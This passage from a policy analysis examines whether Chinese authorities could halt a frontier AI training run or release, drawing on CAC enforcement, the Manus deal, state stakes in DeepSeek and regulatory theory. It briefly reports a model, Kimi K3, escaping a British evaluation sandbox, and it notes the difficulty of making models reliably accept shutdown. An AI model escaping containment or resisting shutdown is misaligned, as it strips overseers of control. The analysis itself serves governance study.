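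Two smaller actions are more relevant to a safety halt. The authorities took down nine open-source datasets, so they are willing to remove published AI material from the Chinese internet if they consider it illegal. Neither account names the datasets or explains what was wrong with them. The internet office in Zhejiang, the home province of DeepSeek and Alibaba, also ordered fixes after examining models' content review, training data safety and vulnerability to poisoning. The fixes included frequent regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests to check that a change has not brought back a fault.

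Of the campaign's actions, Zhejiang's order comes closest to a technical finding that changed how a company develops its models. Xinhua does not name the companies that had to make the fixes. It mentions DeepSeek and Alibaba only as examples of good behavior, DeepSeek for detecting anomalies in the data it collects and Alibaba for better matching of banned content. It also mentions MiniMax for blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software, so the campaign did cover cyberattacks, but as something users do with a service. Xinhua does not mention any test of what the models could do without those filters.

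In the second phase the CAC turned to disinformation, impersonation, violent content and harm to minors. By September 2 the authorities had acted against another 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The CAC listed Doubao, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao among the services that had tightened their review of training data and output.

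### Penalties for ByteDance over missing labels

On April 28, 2026, the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI-generated content effectively: the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the image and video platform Jimeng, and Maoxiang, an app for chatting with virtual characters. A regulation in force since September 2025 requires visible labels for viewers and hidden metadata for tracing a file's origin (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026).

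The CAC had found the AI labeling failures in recent inspections. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problem, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties. None of these accounts mentions a suspension or a fine for the company.

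The CAC has been harsher with other apps. In November 2025 it had some removed from app stores for breaking the same labeling rules, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The CAC may have treated ByteDance more gently because the company is important or because its failures were less serious. The public statements are not detailed enough to determine which.

In the ByteDance case, the finding clearly came before the penalty, and the CAC publicly named a favored developer, so it is good evidence that ordinary enforcement reaches large companies. But an inspector can see whether a video has a label, and the remedy is to add one. If an evaluator reported that a model might help someone build a weapon, officials would first have to decide whether to believe the finding, and a label would not fix the problem.

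### Meta's purchase of Manus

The state's most forceful intervention in an AI company in 2026 was meant to keep Manus Chinese. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as writing research reports. Its Chinese founders launched it in March 2025 and later moved the business to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus. Reports of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

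Some officials in Beijing disliked the sale of Manus from the beginning. They saw the company as an example of China's strength in AI and feared that other start-ups would follow it abroad, according to Mint's *How Meta’s newest acquisition target got around worries over its ties*. At the time, Beijing appeared to have few ways to influence a company based in Singapore. On January 8, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce announced that it would assess the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026). The Financial Times later reported that China had barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country.

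On April 27 the NDRC prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) is one sentence long and identifies the deciding body as the NDRC-based office that reviews the security of foreign investment. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the order did not name Meta. The NDRC published no finding, so the law firm O'Melveny had to infer the legal basis from the name of the office. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026).

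Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the review to undo a cross-border AI deal. The review existed before the deal, but outsiders had not expected Beijing to use it against a company that had already left China. The lack of a law that clearly covers the release of model weights therefore may not prevent officials from stopping one. If the leadership wanted to stop a release badly enough, the ministries would probably stretch an existing power to do it.

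Meta seems to have suffered much of the harm, since it had already begun to integrate Manus's staff and technology. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the order would have a chilling effect on the Chinese AI industry. Manus recovered quickly. In August it announced that it would soon be independent again and would have to delete some user data from its time under Meta, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) reports that by October Manus had raised more than $500 million and was reopening its Beijing office. Boyu Capital, the early investor in Ant, was one of the two lead investors, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*.

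Manus could keep developing and selling its agent under the order, so the order was not a halt. Manus also built its product on models from Anthropic and others, so its case is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a company that trains frontier models. If anything, the leadership's interest in keeping technology in China gives it a reason to protect such a company.

### The cases compared

| Case | What stopped | Who decided | Public reason | Speed | Cost | Later change |
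|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2020 | Share listing | Reportedly Xi, through regulators and the exchange | Changed financial regulation | One day after the summons | $34.4 billion offering, then a 7.1 billion yuan fine | Overhaul ended in July 2023 |
| Alibaba, 2021 | Exclusive deals with merchants | Market regulator | Abuse of market dominance | Three and a half months from raid to fine | 18.2 billion yuan | Three years of compliance checks |
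| Didi, 2021 | New users and app downloads | CAC | Risks to data and national security, with 16 violations a year later | Two days after the listing | 8 billion yuan, market share and the New York listing | New users allowed after 18 months |
| Human-like services, 2026 | Personalized agents on Doubao and Qwen | The companies, as new rules took effect | "Product adjustment" (Doubao) | Three months from final rules to closure | Probably small | Agencies had already softened the draft |
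| CAC campaign, 2026 | Over 14,000 sites, apps and agents | CAC and local offices | Missing filings and labels, weak filters, poisoned data | About nine weeks | Probably small for leading developers | Second phase on other content |
| ByteDance labels, 2026 | No service | CAC and local offices | Missing AI labels | Soon after inspections | Undisclosed | Ordered to correct the labels |
| Manus, 2026 | Sale to Meta | NDRC office | None | Four months after the deal | A purchase worth at least $2 billion | Independent again, with new investors |

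The table's apparent pattern, that the state moves fast when party authority, data or content is at stake, holds only in part. The state restricted Ant and Didi within days, but the Manus order took four months, even though officials feared losing technology to an American company. The rules on companion chatbots took seven months to go from draft to enforcement. Ant also fits the pattern only if Ma's speech mattered more than the risks of his company's lending.

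Timing may explain the difference better. Ant was about to sell shares to the public and Didi had just done so. Each day of delay would have made the listing harder to undo. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to undo. Officials who saw a release the same way could act just as quickly, but only if they knew about it beforehand and already distrusted the model or its developer.

The table also shows no case of the state stopping a leading model because an evaluator found a dangerous capability. The closest counterexamples are from 2026 and are not in the table. Agencies restricted the use of OpenClaw in state bodies, but no favored developer owned it. Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Tencent and Moonshot limited their models' cyber abilities, but as far as outsiders know, the companies made those decisions themselves.

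A counterexample could exist without being widely known. Provincial regulators publish many notices that the national and foreign press never covers, and an official can telephone a company and leave no public record. Users would notice at once if Doubao went offline, so a long halt to a major public service could hardly stay secret. An order to end a training run or withhold a model might go unnoticed outside the company. The lack of known cases is therefore strong evidence that the state has not halted a major public service for long, but much weaker evidence that it has not stopped a training run or a release.

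Observers have also had few chances to see such a halt, because Chinese models with serious hacking skills appeared only in 2026. The Chinese government took no public action against the developers after Irregular tested GLM-5.3 or after Kimi K3 escaped from a British sandbox. Both findings came from foreign evaluators, whom Chinese officials may not trust, and both models were already public or about to be.

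## Whether state control makes a halt easier or harder

State control makes a halt easier to carry out but harder to start. If the top leaders wanted DeepSeek to end a training run, officials could probably make it do so within days, even if no law clearly allowed it. But evaluators such as CAICT depend on ministries that promote the industry, and state-owned companies now own part of DeepSeek. Few people therefore have both the knowledge and the motive to persuade the leaders that a halt is necessary.

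### Levers that need no statute

Officials can start by summoning a company's executives. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that seven Chinese developers had relayed customers' requests to its Claude models to collect the answers. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 22 the CAC had summoned all seven and was concentrating on DeepSeek and Moonshot. CAC officials went to both companies' offices to interview senior executives and staff. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reports that Beijing feared the companies had leaked military, police and corporate information to the United States. At that point the CAC had not decided on a penalty.

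This is the closest known case of a technical finding bringing regulators into a leading developer's offices. The finding came from an American competitor, so distrust of foreign sources does not always keep Chinese officials from acting. They took no public action over GLM-5.3's hacking skills or Kimi K3's escape from a British sandbox, perhaps because the CAC ordinarily handles data leaks but not dangerous abilities. The CAC also seems to have responded more to vivid examples than to scale. It focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report, although Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges. During such a visit, an official could demand that a company pause a training run, and its executives would find it hard to refuse, but no account of this investigation mentions such a demand.

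Party committees inside companies could give the state earlier notice of a dangerous model. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper on AI governance, explains that Chinese law requires private companies to maintain a party organization, which lets the party-state directly observe the technology they are developing and perhaps gives it growing influence over that technology. There is no well-known case of a party committee stopping a model. A committee could report a training run to officials, but its members usually work for the company and would suffer if the company's next model failed.

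Golden shares are small state shareholdings with special rights, and they put an official's nominee on the board. In January 2023 an entity under the investment fund of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary. The subsidiary then appointed a director with the same name as a mid-level CAC official. According to The Irish Times (2023), the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site, Youku, and its web browser. Asia Fund Managers reports that a fund connected to the CAC also owns 1 percent of an important ByteDance unit and nominated one of its three directors.

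The other directors could outvote a single nominee, although few would ignore someone who spoke for the CAC. A bigger obstacle is that Alibaba's golden share is in its entertainment business, which brought in about 4 percent of the group's revenue. A director there might never hear about a Qwen training run. The Standard's *Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent* reported that it was unclear at the time of the purchase how Beijing would use the shares.

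Officials now also require some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, explains that officials choose these people by their importance to the country as well as their seniority. By September the restrictions covered some spouses and children, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. New rules that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security. Officials could threaten a founder with a travel ban to get a training run stopped, but the ban itself cannot stop the run, because researchers kept in China can continue working.

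The state could physically stop a training run by cutting off its computing power. Donald Trump said that Beijing had largely refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted China to develop its own, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Blocking purchases slows future training but does not interrupt a run already under way. To do that, officials would have to find out which data center the developer was using, then order it to cut off the developer or have its electricity switched off. Asia Society attributes much of the influence over computing infrastructure to Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier responsible for industry, so the officials best able to cut off computing power are also responsible for growth.

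### State investors in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 brought in state money but gave the state very few votes. The first, in June, raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and about 980 million from the government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The fund had at one point planned to lead the round, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

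The fund was the only outside investor to invest directly in DeepSeek and keep its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The others invested through a partnership that Liang manages, and they cannot sell for five years. At the reported valuation of about 330 billion yuan, the fund's money would have bought roughly 0.3 percent of the company, which is too little to outvote Liang unless the fund has undisclosed special rights.

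DeepSeek's second funding round was twice as large as its first. Media reports at the end of October put it at 105.5 billion yuan and the company's value at 615.5 billion yuan. In November the company register showed 31 new partners in an investment vehicle that owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek (郑 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*).

State-linked companies clearly took part in the round. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports that the investment arms of China Mobile, a state telephone company, and CITIC Securities, a state-backed broker, each contributed 7.65 percent of the vehicle's capital. China Telecom contributed about 2.87 percent, bringing the total for these three to about 18 percent. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* also lists entities linked to the insurer China Life and the investment bank CICC. Media reports put the state-owned share of the round at 27 percent, which is plausible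 given the names in the register, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it. If correct, the state-linked investors in this round own nearly 5 percent of the company.

DeepSeek's state investors cannot vote on what it trains. IT之家 puts Liang's direct and indirect holdings at about 67 percent. According to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, some state investors stayed out because they disliked the arrangement, while investors could negotiate almost nothing and received limited information. The government has much stronger ways to influence DeepSeek than owning shares.

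The shares matter more for their effect on the investors. China Mobile's contribution is about 8 billion yuan, and a long halt would reduce its value. China Mobile is large enough to absorb the loss, but its managers would have a reason to argue for a mild response. CITIC Securities has an additional interest because DeepSeek has hired it to prepare a share listing in Shanghai. These investors joined even though the CAC had been questioning DeepSeek's staff in September, so they evidently did not expect the investigation to do the company serious harm.

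DeepSeek reportedly plans to file for the listing by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027. Until trading starts, regulators can threaten to delay the listing, a less abrupt step than when they suspended Ant's. DeepSeek might then agree to pause a model without a formal order. After the listing, ordinary shareholders would also lose money if regulators halted a model.

### Why control could make a halt easier

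A Chinese developer would have little chance of resisting an order from the country's top leaders. The CAC can summon a company and, as Stan points out, does not need a court proceeding to act. DeepSeek could in theory challenge a formal order in court, but that would put at risk the state approvals it needs for its chatbot, its listing and its employees' travel. An American developer that received a similar order could campaign publicly against it and ask a judge to suspend it.

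Lobbying is also weaker once leaders have made up their minds. During the crackdown that began in 2020, Beijing destroyed much of a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites this as evidence that leaders would accept economic losses for political goals. Companies and scholars got the 2023 draft rules on generative AI softened, but the CAC had published the draft and they had three months to lobby. A developer that received a sudden order might have only hours to respond and no draft to comment on.

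Companies also tend to obey quickly because officials can apply several kinds of pressure at once. They can question a founder, threaten his company's listing and restrict his family's travel in the same week.

These points concern what happens after the leaders decide. The state's power over DeepSeek doesn't help an evaluator with a worrying result if no senior official asks for the result.

### Why control could make a halt harder

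CAICT has little independence from MIIT and no protected right to publish a result against the ministry's wishes. In a country with a free press and independent courts, an evaluator whose warning was ignored could go to a newspaper or testify in a lawsuit. An evaluator in China who did so would risk much more than losing a contract.

The state's shares in developers can also protect them. When Beijing took a golden share in Alibaba and planned one in Tencent, Banny Lam, an investment analyst, called the news "slightly positive". He thought the stakes could help the companies win approval for new businesses and lower the risk of another clampdown. DeepSeek's new shareholders may hope for similar protection. Officials who approved the investment would also be embarrassed to learn that the company had built something dangerous.

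Officials often gain by hiding bad news, as in the Sanlu case. An official could be punished at once for raising a false alarm about a national champion, but he faces no penalty for staying silent unless the danger becomes real and investigators trace it back to him.

Local governments also protect developers, because an official who has spent public money on one has a personal reason to doubt a bad test result. After the 2017 national AI plan, provinces and cities built research parks and offered subsidies to attract AI companies. They already had plenty of money for this, since Chinese governments at all levels had set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper.

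Beijing can punish concealment, and the security ministries and party committees give it sources of information other than CAICT and local officials. But these remedies work only if someone higher up already suspects a problem. The United States has a related weakness, since its testers depend on developers' cooperation. However, an American evaluator, journalist or member of Congress can raise an alarm without permission from the government that promotes the industry.

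### Angela Zhang's cycle of leniency and severity

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whose book *High Wire* examines the crackdown on technology companies, describes Chinese regulation as a cycle. Regulators first give companies room to grow, then suddenly become severe, and then relax again, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, expanded with few restrictions until 2020. She explains the swings with a model based on the main players' incentives, which Hendrix (2024) calls a "dynamic pyramid model" in *How China Regulates Tech*.

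Those incentives could produce sudden changes. While the leaders support an industry, a regulator gains little by punishing it. Once the leaders turn against it, a regulator that holds back can look disloyal, and agencies compete to appear tough. The damage to growth then gives the leaders a reason to relax.

Angela Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that China's generative AI rules and local AI laws do little to protect the public, but that they help the industry by giving it information and coordinating its efforts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes her view that leniency may give Chinese companies a "short-term competitive advantage" over American and European ones. According to the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, she also warned that by the time China's leaders understood the full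 harm from AI, it might be too late to reverse.

On this account, while leaders wanted the industry to grow, a safety finding against a favored developer would probably lead to a quiet request to fix the problem. After a visible disaster, the same finding could contribute to a sudden crackdown, which might also affect developers whose models had passed their tests. By then, the evaluator's report would be more useful for assigning blame than for preventing harm.

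Her paper came out before Beijing's AI warnings and enforcement campaign of 2026, so China may now be less lenient than she described. But the campaign mostly concerned labels, content and filings, where rules already existed. The law professor Zhang Linghan gives a more favorable account in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), describing quick, targeted responses when technology began to cause "tangible social concerns". The two scholars disagree about how orderly the process is, but in both accounts regulators mostly wait for visible trouble, which a laboratory result about an unreleased model does not cause.

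### Bargaining among agencies

In the 1980s the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied Chinese energy policy and helped develop the idea of "fragmented authoritarianism", in which nobody can overrule the top leadership, but power beneath it is divided among agencies and local governments. Agencies of the same rank cannot give each other orders, so they bargain. A proposal that needs several agencies' support may move slowly, lose its strictest parts or fail. The top leaders can settle these disputes, but they have time for only a few.

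China's AI policymaking is fairly fragmented. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the country's early AI regulations to mid-level officials, academics, journalists, engineers and policy researchers at technology companies, who influenced the rules through public debate, technical workshops and "bureaucratic wrangling". Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design", because Xi has divided the AI portfolio among senior leaders instead of putting it under one chain of command. This keeps any one of them from becoming too powerful but makes coordination harder.

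The NDRC's rise has added another agency to the bargaining. It was the second agency to sign the 2023 generative AI rules, after the CAC, and the order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. The NDRC also promotes reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. Because these reviews cover regulations, they would not necessarily delay an order against one company, but they give the NDRC practice in arguing that a security measure would do too much economic harm.

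If this literature is right, a safety finding would lead to a compromise like the one in the cyberattack example, in which the developer holds back the weights but keeps training. MIIT might also secure time for the developer to make repairs, and the CAC might get a new reporting duty. Few agencies would prefer ending the training to these milder measures.

Both accounts can explain the investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot, so this one case cannot settle which is better. As the bargaining account would predict, the CAC could open the investigation without waiting for others because leaked data is part of its own mandate. The lack of an early penalty fits Angela Zhang's view that regulators are lenient toward AI companies.

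The two accounts differ more clearly about what would happen if the leaders became alarmed. Angela Zhang's cycle implies that agencies would rush to act, possibly too harshly. The bargaining account implies that agencies would keep competing over who controls the response and what it should cover. For an evaluator, the leaders' mood is decisive in the first account, but in the second it also matters a great deal which agency receives the report.

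### How long a halt would last

A halt to training is easy to undo. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it and can usually continue from the last one, so a company that keeps its chips and staff could restart soon after officials allowed it. China's leaders would need to stay willing to enforce the halt for as long as the danger lasted, even as American competitors released new models.

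Past restrictions on technology companies ended when priorities changed. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* describes the government acquiring a share in an Alibaba subsidiary as it rolled back the crackdown. Officials lifted some severe restrictions but gained a lasting presence inside the company. A safety halt could end the same way, with DeepSeek resuming training in return for accepting a state-nominated director or submitting regular reports. Whether that was acceptable would depend on whether the new supervisor could understand the model's risks.

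Controls that support self-reliance have lasted better so far. The travel restrictions, for example, expanded to cover more people between May and September 2026. A safety halt would not serve that goal, and pressure to end it would grow as DeepSeek's planned listing approached.

If a model had learned to attack networks, a halt might need to last only a few months, which could be enough time to retrain the model or limit access to it. Loss of control could take much longer to fix, since nobody can say how long it would take to make a model reliably accept shutdown. A written order requiring the model to pass a specified test before training resumed would help in either case, because an official who wanted to lift it early would have to explain why. An order given by telephone would end if the person who gave it changed his mind or lost his job.

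### Whether outsiders could confirm a halt

Foreign governments and rival companies would find it very hard to confirm that a training run had stopped. Even the CAC's investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot became public through unnamed sources in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Neither company had commented publicly when Stan wrote about it. Unnamed sources also revealed the travel restrictions, and MIIT did not answer Bloomberg's questions about them.

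DeepSeek's ownership is easier to check than its training runs because China has a public register of companies but not of training runs. Reporters used the company register to identify the new investors before DeepSeek had confirmed anything about the funding round.

A missed release date would be an ambiguous sign of a secret order to halt, because the company could blame American restrictions, which did contribute to the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Stock exchange rules might reveal such an order at Alibaba or Z.AI. Both have shares that trade in Hong Kong, where companies must generally disclose information likely to move their share price. An order to abandon a flagship model would probably qualify, although Beijing could claim that it was a state secret. DeepSeek will have similar duties if it lists in Shanghai, but mainland regulators would enforce them.

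Beijing might also announce a halt that had not happened. Satellite images can suggest whether a data center is running, but not which model its chips are training, and a developer could move the work to another site. Reliable confirmation would probably require inspectors to examine the developer's computers and records. Asia Society notes that when Chinese researchers ask for access to American models to assess their safety, people in Washington can easily suspect an attempt to obtain sensitive technology. Beijing would suspect American inspectors at DeepSeek of the same thing. Travel restrictions also give researchers fewer chances to mention in informal conversations abroad that a project had stopped.

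This difficulty makes a halt harder to justify within China. If Washington could not confirm that DeepSeek had stopped, it would have little reason to ask American developers to slow down in return. Chinese leaders would then bear all the disadvantages of a halt while their competitors continued, and officials who opposed it could make that argument from the start.
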